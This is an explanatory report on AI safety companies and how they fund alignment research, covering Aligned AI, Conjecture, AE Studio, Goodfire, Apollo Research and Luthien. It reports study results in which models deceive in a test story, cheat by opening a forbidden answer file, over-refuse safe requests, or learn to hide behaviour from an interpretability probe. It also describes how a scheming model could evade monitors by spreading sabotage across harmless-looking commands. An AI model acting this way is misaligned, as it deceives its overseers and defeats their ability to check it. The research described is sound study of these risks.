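The later products did move towards concerns that customers already had. EquitAI makes language models produce gender-neutral text, and faAIr measures and ranks gender bias in models. Aligned AI won a prize for the two in 2023 for reducing algorithmic bias. In 2022 the company had also released a free, open-source tool that uses one language model to screen requests sent to another and block attempts to get around its safety rules. EnSpire Oxford's undated interview *Rebecca Gorman, co-founder of Aligned AI* describes ACE, EquitAI and a third method, ClassifAI, as products, but how much they earned is unclear.

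Aligned AI did not have much money to develop them. Kahn reported a $730,000 investment from individual backers in 2023, at a valuation of $24 million. That would employ about three researchers for a year at the $250,000 each assumed earlier. The investors would have received only about 3% of the company, so they were unlikely to gain much control over it. Gorman told EnSpire Oxford that she had otherwise relied on the company's own resources, and that no grants or competitions had helped.

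Aligned AI's legal commitment to its mission is hard to establish. The EA Forum's *Aligned AI* page calls it a benefit corporation, but Britain has no direct equivalent of Delaware's public benefit corporation. Companies House, the official register, lists it as a private limited company incorporated in December 2021. Its founders could have written a public purpose into its articles, which would give directors some legal protection if they put safety first. Small British companies may leave the profit and loss account out of their public filings, so the register might not show whether the business made money.

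### A chaperone for chatbots

In August 2025 Aligned AI turned to another existing public worry, people becoming emotionally attached to chatbots. In *AI Chaperones Are (Really) All You Need to Prevent Parasocial Relationships*, Rath, Armstrong and Gorman (2025) proposed having a second AI read each conversation and interrupt if a one-sided attachment was forming. They had Anthropic's Claude write 30 conversations of 20 messages each. The user grew attached to the chatbot in ten of them, the chatbot merely flattered the user in another ten, and neither happened in the rest.

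A Claude model then acted as the chaperone. After every message, it made five separate judgments of the whole conversation so far and blocked the conversation only if all five agreed. It caught all ten conversations that showed attachment, after 2.2 messages on average, and wrongly blocked none of the other 20. When a simple majority was enough to block, it also blocked six of the ten flattering conversations. When a single vote was enough, it blocked nine of the flattering conversations and three of the harmless ones.

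Thirty conversations are too few for the perfect score to mean much. Even if real conversations resembled these, catching ten attachments out of ten would be compatible with a true miss rate of about a quarter. Real users are also likely to be less obvious than characters Claude wrote to illustrate a category. Claude both wrote and judged the conversations.

The chaperone would also take a lot of computation. To supervise a conversation of 20 equally long messages, it would have to process the equivalent of 1,050 messages. Rath and colleagues suggest using a smaller model, or stopping as soon as one of the five judgments is negative.

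This work is useful but has little to do with ACE. It requires only careful instructions to a model that another company built, not a new theory of how to extend human values. A chatbot company could write similar instructions itself, which would make the chaperone hard to sell.

Aligned AI was still active in November 2025, when it promoted a podcast in which Gorman discussed AI companions and the mystique around AI. It is unclear whether the company had paying customers in 2026.

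### Conjecture and Cognitive Emulation

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour launched Conjecture in 2022. Several early staff came from EleutherAI, a volunteer group that had published open language models. Conjecture's backers included the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross and the founders of the payments company Stripe. Their investment let Conjecture hire researchers before it had anything to sell, while a separate team worked on products, including Verbalize, a speech-to-text tool.

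Conjecture's main safety proposal was Cognitive Emulation, a way of building AI that reasons as people do and has limits its designers understand. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, describes it as an architecture designed to limit what AI systems can do and to make their reasoning understandable and controllable.

A large language model usually turns a question into an answer through billions of calculations that nobody can follow. Leahy and Alfour wanted a system whose work people could trace from start to finish. A chess program of this kind would play well for the same reasons that a good human player does, rather than by some alien method. People have long experience of how human reasoning goes wrong, so they would have a better idea of what to expect from such a system.

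An ordinary model asked to review a contract might simply advise the client not to sign. A system closer to Conjecture's idea would list the contract's obligations, compare each with the client's instructions, and pass any conflict to a lawyer. Each step would have a narrow job, and a person could check its output before the next began. If the advice was wrong, the lawyer could find the step that had failed.

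Some customers, such as law firms and hospitals, would pay for a system whose steps they can follow. They have to explain their decisions, and an error they can trace is easier to correct and defend. But the steps might still use language models, whose inner workings remain opaque, and a chain of understandable steps can produce a result that nobody expected. The design also deliberately limits what the system can do. If an unrestricted model finds better answers, many customers will choose it, and a company with investors would struggle to keep the limits.

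An anonymous critique on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2023 argued that Conjecture had no clear plan for balancing safety against its investors' wish for profit. It also called the company's published research weak. By then Conjecture had moved most of its research effort to Cognitive Emulation, so the criticism of its earlier papers applied less to the new programme than the criticism of its funding did.

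Selling products early matters less if investors are willing to wait, and by 2026 many were. Singh, citing The Economist, counts 29 new independent AI labs that had raised $23 billion over two years. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024, had raised $8 billion while promising only one product, a safe superintelligence. Such a lab avoids the distraction of building products such as a transcription tool. But it has to keep investors confident for years without sales, and impressive new capabilities are an obvious way to do that.

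### How AE Studio pays for its research

AE Studio has an ordinary business whose clients may have no interest in AI safety. It began by building data science systems and apps for companies that lacked the skills to build their own. It now sells prototypes and custom AI systems, and helps large firms modernise their technology. AE Studio says its clients include the software company Azul, the private school network Alpha School and the brain-implant maker Blackrock Neurotech.

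AE Studio first spent its research money on brain-computer interfaces, which let people control machines directly with brain signals. It hoped these would make people more capable, and so better able to solve problems such as AI alignment. After 2022 it concluded that advanced AI might arrive too soon for that plan to help, and moved its internal research to alignment.

Consulting is a slow way for AE to subsidise its research, because almost every extra dollar of revenue requires extra work. Suppose a consultant brings in $300,000 a year and costs $250,000. Five consultants would then pay for one researcher at $250,000. If clients negotiated the fees down by 10%, each consultant would contribute only $20,000, and it would take more than twelve to pay for the same researcher. A software company could serve each extra customer much more cheaply, but it would first have to find a product that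 enough people wanted.

In return, the researchers need not study what clients want. AE used that freedom to look for "neglected approaches", plausible ideas that few other researchers were pursuing. It reasoned that the field had explored only a small part of the possible solutions. If most researchers are working on a few popular methods and those methods fail, even an unlikely idea outside them may be worth more than another project on them. AE's staff drew on neuroscience, which suited their earlier work on the brain, and asked other alignment researchers which ideas deserved more attention.

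AE Studio's *AE and AI Alignment* lists two of the results. In one project, researchers trained neural networks to predict their own internal states while learning an ordinary task, and found that this changed the networks fundamentally. The other project, which is closer to a safety method, concerns "self-other overlap", the degree to which a model represents itself and other people in similar ways. The idea came from research on empathy, which suggests that the brain processes another person's pain partly as it processes its own. AE's researchers reasoned that deceiving someone would be harder for a model that represented that person much as it represented itself.

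They tested this in 2024 with a story about a burglar called Bob, who wants to rob whichever of two rooms holds the more expensive object but doesn't know which room that is. They told the model that it would prefer Bob to rob the room with the cheaper object, then asked where it would send him. They counted sending him to the cheaper object as deception.

The researchers then trained each model to produce more similar internal activity for pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they concerned the model or Bob. The training did not directly reward honest answers.

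| Model | Deceptive answers before | Deceptive answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 9.3% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion parameters | 100% | 2.7% |

The smallest model had no detectable loss of general ability, and the larger two lost a little. The effects on deception are large for such an indirect method. But the story is artificial, and the training sentences resembled it closely, so the results don't show how the models would behave in a long task where deception was useful and hard to spot. The test also treats helping a burglar as the honest choice, so a model that is less able to mislead Bob isn't necessarily better at deciding when he should get an answer.

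AE could run this experiment without any consulting client wanting it. The company reports that it has since collaborated on research with Anthropic and with DARPA, the American military's research agency. It is unclear how much of AE's profit goes to research, or whether these partners pay for any of that research.

AE Studio was still doing both paid work and research in 2026. In a summary updated in July, it also made five public commitments to AI agents. One is that it will not train the products it deploys to suppress signals that might bear on an AI system's welfare. That commitment applies to paid work as well as research, so the company could lose a client over it.

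### The case for more alignment start-ups

AE wants other people to start companies too. *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*, a post by Vaniver and co-authors at AE, starts from a survey in which most alignment researchers thought the field was not on track to succeed. It concludes that the field should try more approaches, and that start-ups are a good way to do so because investors will fund many risky attempts in the hope that a few succeed. Eric Ho, who had published his own list of ideas for alignment businesses and later co-founded Goodfire, gave feedback on a draft.

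Their most practical advice is to start small. Someone who tries to solve alignment as a whole may work for years without knowing whether they are making progress. They could instead build something that helps with a narrower problem and find out whether customers think it works. For example, a founder might sell software for running safety experiments and learn within weeks whether it saves researchers time.

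The authors concede in a footnote that founders learn from customer feedback what society believes about a problem, which may differ from the truth, but they think the trade-off is often worthwhile. That seems right for research software, whose users can tell whether an experiment ran. It is much more doubtful for a product marketed as preventing deception by future systems, because today's customers cannot check that claim either.

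The post recommends consulting to people who aren't ready to start a company. Consultants see other firms' mistakes, answer directly to users and learn to deal with people. AE hoped to hire strong engineers for client projects that were mostly unrelated to alignment, and later help some of them launch alignment companies. It also planned a competition with $50,000 in seed funding. When the post appeared in 2024, AE had not yet begun developing alignment start-ups of its own. It expected that, as demand for alignment work grew, such work would eventually make up most of its consulting, and it would then no longer need the cross-subsidy.

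The post also responds to the objection that new AI companies bring the danger closer by making AI more capable. It argues that far more people already work on capabilities than on alignment, so a few safety companies would hardly change the pace. About 70% of the researchers in the authors' survey disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might also advance capabilities. One co-author guessed that voluntary restraint slows capabilities by at most 5% while roughly halving progress on safety. If those numbers are right, restraint makes sense only if a 1% slowdown in capabilities is worth at least 10% of safety progress. But both estimates are guesses, and the survey respondents do alignment research for a living, so they have an interest in the answer.

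Another worry is that customers will pay for methods that work on present models and fail on stronger ones. The authors take this seriously, but reply that a decade of searching for a complete solution has not produced one, so partial progress is worth having. If a method fails as models improve, researchers can use the failure as evidence, which may persuade people whom theoretical arguments have not. Further work might also make the method scale. All of this assumes that the failure arrives gradually enough for someone to notice and respond, and the authors admit that a very rapid jump in AI ability would make it harder to detect in time.

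Some of the sharpest comments were about the founders. One commenter had seen several purpose-driven companies fail because of conflicts between the founders' personal goals, a postponed business plan and their duties to investors. The commenter also warned founders against copying their investors' appetite for risk. An investor with stakes in fifty companies can afford to lose 49 of them, but a founder usually has only one. AE's authors suggested giving each founder a tiny share in the other safety start-ups, so that all of them would gain if one company became enormously valuable. This would spread the financial risk but wouldn't stop founders from choosing projects for their appeal to investors, a danger the authors acknowledged in their reply.

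Another commenter thought the most likely reward was a sale. If the largest AI companies became desperate for alignment expertise within three to five years, they would buy small firms for their staff and methods. A founder hoping for a sale would have a reason not to publish everything, and the buyer would decide what happened to the research afterwards.

A third believed that a commercial research lab would often suit alignment better than a start-up with a single product, and named Conjecture and AE as examples. AE replied that such a lab is harder to set up. AE had "flailed a bit" until it learned to become good at one thing before adding another.

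### How closely sales depended on research

Of the three companies, Aligned AI's sales depended most directly on its research. ACE was both its main scientific result and a product it hoped to sell, so every sale would have put a safety method into use. But the company needed buyers for its findings, and much of its later work concerned gender bias and emotional attachment to chatbots, which companies already had reasons to care about.

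Conjecture could have sold a transcription tool whether or not Cognitive Emulation worked. Its researchers therefore didn't need to please the tool's users, but they did need investors to stay patient until products earned enough to support the research.

The link between revenue and alignment research is weakest at AE Studio. The company doesn't lose consulting clients when an alignment study fails, so it can test strange ideas that nobody would buy. But it would probably lose few clients if it ended the research altogether, so the work continues only as long as the consultancy makes a profit and its owners choose to spend that profit on alignment.

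## Goodfire: selling tools that show how models work

In December 2023 Eric Ho was looking for a business that would make AI safer. He had co-founded RippleMatch, a recruiting company that raised about $80 million, and had left it that year because he feared an AI catastrophe. His *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* lists eleven possible companies. Four would test or monitor the language models that businesses were starting to use. Two would test AI agents or restrict what they could do, and two would defend people and websites against AI-assisted attacks. The other three were closer to research. One would make software for studying the inside of a model, one would supply expert data for training models, and one would automate a job such as talk therapy and need safety research to do it well.

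Comparing AI with finance and cybersecurity, Ho guessed that a mid to high single-digit percentage of all AI spending would go to risk and compliance. If businesses spent $100 billion on AI, risk and compliance would get roughly $5 billion to $9 billion. But companies spend compliance budgets on whatever regulators and lawyers ask about. Ho accepted that many safety start-ups would have to begin with short-term problems and work towards the long-term ones.

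His monitoring product would record every answer a company's model gave, show failures on a dashboard and alert staff to serious ones. It might improve safety by catching a dangerous ability in use and giving the world an early warning, though he expected customers to watch mostly for mundane faults. Competition was already heavy. Start-ups such as Arthur and Arize had raised between $50 million and $100 million each, and Datadog and New Relic already sold monitoring for ordinary software to the same customers.

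He was more tentative about interpretability software, which helps people work out why a model behaves as it does. The science was at an early stage, but researchers would want the software, and so would companies that had to explain their models' decisions. Regulators might one day require it.

### From the list to a company

Ho chose interpretability, and in 2024 he co-founded Goodfire in San Francisco with Tom McGrath, who had started DeepMind's interpretability team, and Dan Balsam, RippleMatch's founding engineer. Business Wire's *Goodfire Raises $7M to Break Open the Black Box of Generative AI*, the first funding announcement, lists reducing catastrophic risks as one of the company's aims.

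The first product was a kit for software developers. Developers normally change a chatbot's behaviour by rewriting its instructions. Goodfire's *Feature steering for reliable and expressive AI engineering* explains that the kit let them adjust the model's internal representation of a concept directly.

Monitoring also remained part of the plan, as one use of the interpretability tools. Ho had expected to give the software away and charge for support. Goodfire instead publishes its research freely and rents its tools to other AI companies, according to the journalist Harry Booth in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*.

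### What the tools read

A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers, then changes those numbers through dozens of layers of calculation. The intermediate numbers are called activations. Anyone who runs the model can record them, but they are unlabelled, so interpretability researchers try to find out what they represent and how the model uses them.

This has been harder than many of them hoped. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes the excitement in 2023, when researchers found combinations of neurons that seemed to correspond to single concepts. Then different teams mapped the same model and got different results. A combination labelled "God" responded to many kinds of vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. For practical tasks such as detecting lies, the maps generally did no better than simpler methods.

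The simplest of those methods is a linear probe. Suppose a model had only three activations, averaging (0.2, 0.5, 0.1) when it made true statements and (0.8, 0.5, 0.4) when it made false ones. Subtracting the true averages from the false ones gives (0.6, 0, 0.3), the direction in which false statements differ. To score a new statement, the researcher multiplies each of its activations by the matching number in that direction and adds the results. The average true statement scores 0.15 and the average false one 0.60. A new statement with activations (0.7, 0.9, 0.3) scores 0.51, close to the false average, so it is probably false. Real probes work on thousands of activations, but the arithmetic still takes little compute.

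### Using probes to reduce false claims

In February 2026 Goodfire used probes to make a model invent fewer facts. To train a model to do this, a developer has to know which of its claims are false. Checking them takes a human expert or a second model with web access, and both are too slow and expensive for the many thousands of answers that training requires.

Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* describes paying for the checking once and using probes from then on. The researchers collected long factual answers from Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google with 12 billion parameters. Google's Gemini 2.5, with web search, labelled the claims in them as true or false. The researchers trained probes on the matching activations and used them in four stages:

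1. One probe finds the specific claims in an answer, such as a name or a date.
2. Another judges whether each claim is false.
3. When it flags a claim, the model writes several possible corrections or retractions.
4. Two more probes grade them, one for corrections and one for retractions, and the grades become the reward that training tries to increase.

About 360 rounds of training cost $2,500, or roughly $7 a round. The same money would have paid for three to five rounds with Gemini as the judge. On 999 test questions in subjects from medicine to law, the full system produced 58% fewer false claims, and the model did no worse on standard tests of ability.

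Most of that improvement came from correcting answers as the model wrote them. About 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place, and 12.5 came from direct fixes. The largest share, 35 points, came from early corrections that kept the model from building further mistakes on the first one. Goodfire got 24.9 points of this kind from the original model by inserting corrections, with no new training. So the result is good evidence that probes can help fact-check answers live, and weaker evidence that they can train a model to be more truthful without live corrections.

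### What customers buy

A probe can check what a chatbot writes by reusing numbers the chatbot has already calculated, which costs less and adds less delay than having a second language model check everything. In an interview with Latent Space, Goodfire's staff described probes that add almost no delay and safety filters that act on individual words. The Japanese company Rakuten uses such probes to detect personal data, according to Goodfire's list of its research.

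In 2025 Fast Company reported that Goodfire also earned revenue by sending teams to help clients understand and control their models.

Other clients want to extract scientific discoveries from models. Goodfire studied a model that the company Prima Mente had trained on chemical markings on DNA, and identified a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. It has also worked with the Mayo Clinic and with the Arc Institute, whose Evo 2 model is trained on DNA. *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, Goodfire's account of its 2026 funding, presents scientific discovery and controlling how models behave as the company's two main lines of work.

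A hospital looking for biomarkers does not need to know whether a chatbot would deceive its developer, so this work could draw staff away from safety. A commenter from the evaluator Apollo Research had warned Ho about this kind of drift in 2023. McGrath answers that the scientific and safety work share their most important tool, the AI agents Goodfire is building to investigate other models. Goodfire needs these agents for science, and he expects them to be among the best ways to check a general-purpose model before release. If he is right, biomarker contracts pay for safety tools without anyone having to give away the profit.

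### Investors and control

Goodfire raised its first $7 million in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners. In April 2025 it raised $50 million in a round that Menlo Ventures led and Anthropic joined (Silicon Valley Daily, *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A*, 2025). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called research into how models work one of the best bets for making AI systems understandable. In February 2026 B Capital led a $150 million round that valued the company at $1.25 billion.

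Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, as Ho had recommended in 2023. He thought stronger controls might be preferable in principle, but OpenAI's board had just dismissed its chief executive and then taken him back, and Ho expected investors to avoid unusual structures for a while. He also saw little need for such controls at companies that "do not pose much catastrophic risk themselves". That view was reasonable for a seller of testing software but is less so for a company that helps train the most capable models, as Goodfire now does. Goodfire's announcement of the 2026 round names the investors but not the board members or who elects them.

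Later that year, OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire for more than four times its February valuation, but the companies did not agree on a sale. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. OpenAI's staff had spent the summer trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. A Chinese summary of the report, IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, says there was no deal because Goodfire's managers thought that staying independent and selling to several AI developers might be worth more in the long run. It also puts Anthropic's stake at only $1 million, which is unlikely to give Anthropic much influence.

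Staying independent probably helps safety, because several developers can use the tools instead of one. But the reported motive was commercial, so the refusal is weak evidence of what Goodfire would do if safety and profit conflicted.

### An assessor inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Goodfire's researchers will work at OpenAI and use Goodfire's platform to monitor training runs, trace unwanted behaviour to its causes and improve alignment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that their main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings.

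Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI, calls Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), because nobody has defined the "deep access" Goodfire is to receive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work, but was glad OpenAI was getting the help.

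His description fits the published terms. An engineer who finds a fault in a training run and helps to fix it has made the model safer, which may do more good than a report. But the public learns about the fault only if Goodfire chooses to publish it, and Goodfire has a reason to be tactful because it hopes to sell its tools to companies like OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflict-of-interest disclosure and cooling-off periods, which could reduce the problem.

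### The objection to training on a model's internal signals

Goodfire's early tools let people inspect and adjust finished models. In February 2026, in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, McGrath announced the larger ambition of letting developers see what a model is learning from each training example and choose what it keeps. If a text teaches both arithmetic and talking like a pirate, they could keep only the arithmetic. Developers now train a model, test it and try again if they dislike the result.

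Many safety researchers consider this dangerous, and some call training against a monitor "the Most Forbidden Technique". *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, explains the worry. Suppose a developer detects plans to deceive in a model's activations and penalises them. The model may stop planning to deceive, or it may represent the same plans in a form that the detector misses, since either change avoids the penalty. In the second case, the developer can no longer tell that anything is wrong.

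McGrath agreed that careless versions of the method fail in this way. In its work on false claims, Goodfire guarded against this by running the probes on a frozen copy of the model, which training could not alter. The trained model's grade could improve only if it wrote different text, because changes to its own activations would not affect the copy's. Goodfire found that the probes still worked on the trained model.

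A stricter test followed in November. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on arithmetic puzzles in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The instructions gave only a range containing the target. A file held the exact target, but the researchers told the model not to open it. The model could also win honestly every time, because the target was always the lowest number in the range.

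Ordinary training rewarded correct answers however the model got them. Within ten updates, the model went from opening the file in about 15% of attempts to opening it in 100%. When the researchers subtracted a probe's score for forbidden behaviour from the reward, cheating almost disappeared and the model solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly. The effect carried over to chess puzzles that the model had not trained on. The version with ordinary training opened a forbidden answer file 99% of the time, while the versions trained with a probe did so at most 0.4% of the time.

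The original probe's accuracy after training depended on how the researchers had used its score. It fell from 98% to 57%, little better than guessing, when they let training adjust the model's activations directly to lower the score. When they used the score only as a reward, the probe's accuracy stayed between 87% and 90%. In every version, a new probe fitted to the trained model was 97% to 98% accurate.

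Fel and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained models to refuse harmful requests, but the worst case was more serious. After 400 updates of direct training against a probe, the original probe rated harmful answers as safer than harmless ones more often than not, so a developer who relied on it would have been worse off than with no monitor. A refitted probe again recovered most of the lost accuracy.

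These results support the critics' view of the crude method and Goodfire's view of the careful one, at least in small models. But refitting a probe requires labelled examples of the behaviour, which are easy to get when cheating means opening a named file. If a model had learned a kind of deception that nobody had noticed, the developer would have no examples to fit a new probe with, and the old one might not detect it.

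The frozen copy has its own weakness, because a model can learn to write text that only scores well on the probe. With extended training on harmful requests, the answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the probe scored as harmless. Even the best versions before that point refused 14% to 20% of safe requests that only sounded dangerous. These failures are less worrying than a hidden change because people could see them by reading the answers, but a model that produced them would be hard to sell.

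It is also unclear how much the probe added in the puzzle experiment. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* reports a small test in which probes caught nearly all the cheating, but so did a simple search of the model's output. The forbidden file in Fel and colleagues' puzzles would be just as easy to search for. They did compare their method with discarding every attempt that opened the file, and discarding those attempts prevented cheating in only one of three runs. A fixed penalty for opening the file would have been a closer comparison. Probes should be most valuable where the output gives no such clue, but their accuracy is also hardest to confirm in those cases.

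The models in these tests were about 1/300th the size of the largest ones, according to Booth. Thomas Fel expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would make probes more reliable. If he is right, Goodfire's tools would be a good example of what Hobbhahn calls an AGI safety product, one that sells today and also makes much more capable systems safer.

Nick Cammarata, also at Goodfire, interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in an early language model, GPT-2 XL, when he was at OpenAI in 2023. In October 2026, using newer AI tools, he estimated that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. Zvi, in *I Can See Everything*, called this an important advance but warned that the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* that even if each neuron has a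 clear meaning, several together could form part of a dangerous plan that nobody recognises.

### Faster learning and a separate test

Better control over training would also make models more capable. McGrath hopes that models will learn from written feedback with far fewer examples, and he expects a "dramatically better return to scale" from computing power. A developer could use these gains to build a stronger model sooner. McGrath replied to this concern that Goodfire is not trying to build a general superintelligence, and that it wants to speed up alignment methods because others are already racing. Ho had argued in 2023 that it is better to advance safety and capabilities together than to let capabilities advance alone. His argument holds if customers buy the tools mainly to control their models, but Goodfire cannot ensure this because the same software can also make models more capable.

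To address the loss of monitoring, McGrath proposed using one set of interpretability methods for training and keeping a different set for the final check, so that the model is not trained against the methods that check it. The training methods would have to use little compute because developers run them constantly, but the checking methods could be slow and thorough. He acknowledged that such solutions were still hypothetical and needed extensive testing before anyone used them on a frontier model. He also saw a limit to how different the two sets could be. If all the methods share an assumption about how models store concepts, training that defeats one may defeat the others.

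The plan also depends on Goodfire, or someone else, continuing to develop the checking tools. A developer would use the training tools throughout every run, but the checking tools perhaps once before each release. Goodfire can therefore probably earn more from the training tools, which create the risk, than from the tools meant to catch it.

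## Apollo Research: a nonprofit evaluator becomes a company

When Eric Ho published his list of business ideas in December 2023, Marius Hobbhahn replied with a warning. Hobbhahn ran Apollo Research, a London nonprofit that tests AI models for deception, and Apollo had been considering becoming a company itself. He imagined an organisation that builds a product only to pay for safety research. Whenever it has to choose between the two, it puts its best people on the product, because it can't survive without the revenue. He thought the pull of investors, status and growth was much more tangible than the pull of safety.

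He also imagined a firm that starts by testing the most advanced models, since those are the most likely to be dangerous. It soon finds that only a few companies build such models, while many others would pay well for tests of ordinary systems. Its managers can justify each step towards those customers as good for growth or hiring. Eventually some investors have joined only because of the product and some employees only want to ship it, so the firm can't easily return to its original focus.

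Two years later Apollo became a company, with Hobbhahn still in charge.

### From grants to investors

Apollo started in May 2023 with eight researchers and engineers. Its fiscal sponsor, the research charity Rethink Priorities, gave it a legal home and handled its donations. Apollo specialised in studying scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals while secretly pursuing others. It earned some money from the beginning. Apollo Research (2024) listed contract work for the British government's AI Safety Institute and testing for OpenAI among the achievements of its first year.

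Those fees did not cover its costs. In December 2024, Apollo Research (2024) was still looking for donors who would commit seven-figure sums every year, and its leaders were spending much of their time on fundraising.

On 20 January 2026, Apollo announced that it was leaving its sponsor to become a public benefit corporation. Apollo Research (2026) argued that demand for its research and tests was growing too fast for a nonprofit to meet. It added that safety tools were drastically behind what advanced AI required, and that it wanted to shape a market it expected to become large. These are all arguments for growth, which a nonprofit has more difficulty financing because it has no shares to sell.

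The venture capital firm 50Y led the first investment round, which also included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Investors offered more than Apollo accepted, but it did not disclose the amount. Apollo described its backers as people who understood and supported its mission. Their support will be stronger evidence of that if it lasts through a year of poor sales. In 2023, Hobbhahn had advised seeking investors of this kind.

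The investment pays for a new product team, separate from the researchers. Donors still fund part of the research and some of Apollo's governance work, so the research does not depend entirely on the product making a profit. This avoids the worst version of the arrangement Hobbhahn had warned about. The product could still take up the leaders' attention, though, and Apollo lists Hobbhahn himself with the monitoring and product staff.

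The new company also needed the methods and software that the nonprofit had developed with donated money. If it had taken them for free, donors would in effect have given its shareholders a gift. Apollo hired an outside firm to value this intellectual property, and the company bought it from the nonprofit at that price. Apollo did not publish the figure, so outsiders can't judge whether it was fair, but an outside valuation is much better than one by the buyers.

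Apollo left the nonprofit's future undecided. It said only that the remaining money would go to the original mission, for example by supporting other evaluators or research on scheming. Funders had some warning of the change, because Apollo had said publicly at its launch that it might become a company.

### What a mission seat can block

Apollo reserved two board seats for "mission directors", who must be independent of both the company and its funders. They have a special mandate to put the mission before other considerations. This gives them firmer grounds for voting against a profitable plan than the usual duty to balance the mission against those considerations would.

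The third and sixth board seats are reserved for mission directors. The board had only three seats when Apollo announced this, so only one mission director could serve. Apollo chose Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of rapid AI progress.

Kokotajlo has one vote in three, so the other two directors can outvote him if they agree to sell the company or close a research team. He decides the matter only when they disagree. Under Delaware's standard rules, he could stop the board from acting by written consent without a meeting, because that requires every director to agree, but the other two could then hold a meeting and outvote him.

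His position would weaken before it strengthened. The table assumes that every director votes and that a proposal needs a simple majority of the board.

| Seats on the board | Mission directors | Votes needed to pass a proposal | Other directors the mission side needs to block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 of 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 of 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 1 of 4 |

On a board of six, the two mission directors would need one ally to block a proposal by forcing a 3–3 tie, and two allies to pass a proposal of their own, such as a larger research budget. They could block a proposal alone only if the company's rules required at least five votes to pass it.

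Apollo's announcement does not mention a veto or explain who can appoint and remove the mission directors. These powers matter more than the number of seats mission directors hold. If ordinary shareholders can replace a mission director they disagree with, independence from the funders will not survive a serious dispute. Apollo said it was still working on further safeguards.

For now, the seat mainly lets an outsider observe the company. Kokotajlo can read the board's papers, make the other directors explain a decision, and resign if he thinks Apollo has abandoned its purpose. A resignation would embarrass a company that sells its judgment about safety, so the threat of one gives him some influence. But he would be resigning after the decision had been made, and confidentiality duties might limit what he could say about it.

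### Luthien's different choice

Luthien, a much smaller safety organisation that works on tools for coding agents, converted from a nonprofit to a Delaware public benefit corporation in the same year. It gave more immediate reasons for the change. It had joined Seldon Lab, a San Francisco start-up programme that accepts only for-profit companies. It was also still waiting for the US tax authorities to make donations to it tax-deductible, and it found that grants moved more slowly than the market for coding agents.

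There was no intellectual property to buy, because the founders had assigned their work directly to the new company. Luthien spoke to each donor and settled what to do with existing grants case by case.

Luthien's charter allows for a mission director chosen by a separate "Mission Guardian Entity", an idea similar to Anthropic's trust. Apollo did not specify in its announcement who would choose its director. But Luthien has put off filling the seat and has set no deadline.

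The founders hold shares with seven votes each. If all other shares carry one vote, the founders keep a majority of the votes as long as they own more than one-eighth of the company. That would protect the mission from investors through several rounds of funding, but not from the founders themselves. Both have signed pledges to the mission. Apollo has an independent director, who can be outvoted. Nobody else can outvote the founders of Luthien.

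### The case for AGI safety products

Alongside Apollo's announcement, Hobbhahn published *The case for AGI safety products*, in which he argues for tools that are both profitable and useful against the risks of AGI. He defines AGI here as systems that could competently run a research project that would take a human expert six months or longer. He is less confident that his argument applies to far more capable systems.

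The argument depends mostly on how much of what a company learns from today's customers helps with the risks of later systems. Hobbhahn expects the first AI that can automate research to be a larger version of current models, with better memory and more training on long tasks. If so, a good monitoring system built now should only need adapting later. He admits that someone who thinks safety requires a theoretical breakthrough should reject the whole plan.

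The work also has to transfer from ordinary problems to extreme ones. Many businesses will pay to stop an AI agent from leaking private data, but few will pay to find out whether an AI is plotting against its developer. Hobbhahn thinks some tools serve both purposes. For example, strict limits on which files an agent can open protect a company against both a dishonest employee and a misaligned model.

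Work on monitoring customers' agents might transfer only partly to catching scheming models. If a customer's coding agent deletes a database by mistake, it doesn't try to hide this, so a monitor can catch it from the agent's record of commands. A scheming model might spread the same damage over a hundred commands that each look harmless. The software that records commands and alerts staff would still be useful, but a detector tuned on honest mistakes could miss the sabotage. How much transfer is enough depends partly on what the staff would otherwise have worked on.

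Hobbhahn also argues that the market for AI safety tools will be large. If AI takes over much of the economy, the people overseeing it will need tools to keep it safe, just as businesses now need security, on which they spend perhaps 5% to 10% of their technology budgets. He observes that the most influential organisations in almost every field have been companies and governments, rarely nonprofits. He therefore expects large safety companies to appear whatever happens, and wants people who understand extreme risks to run them.

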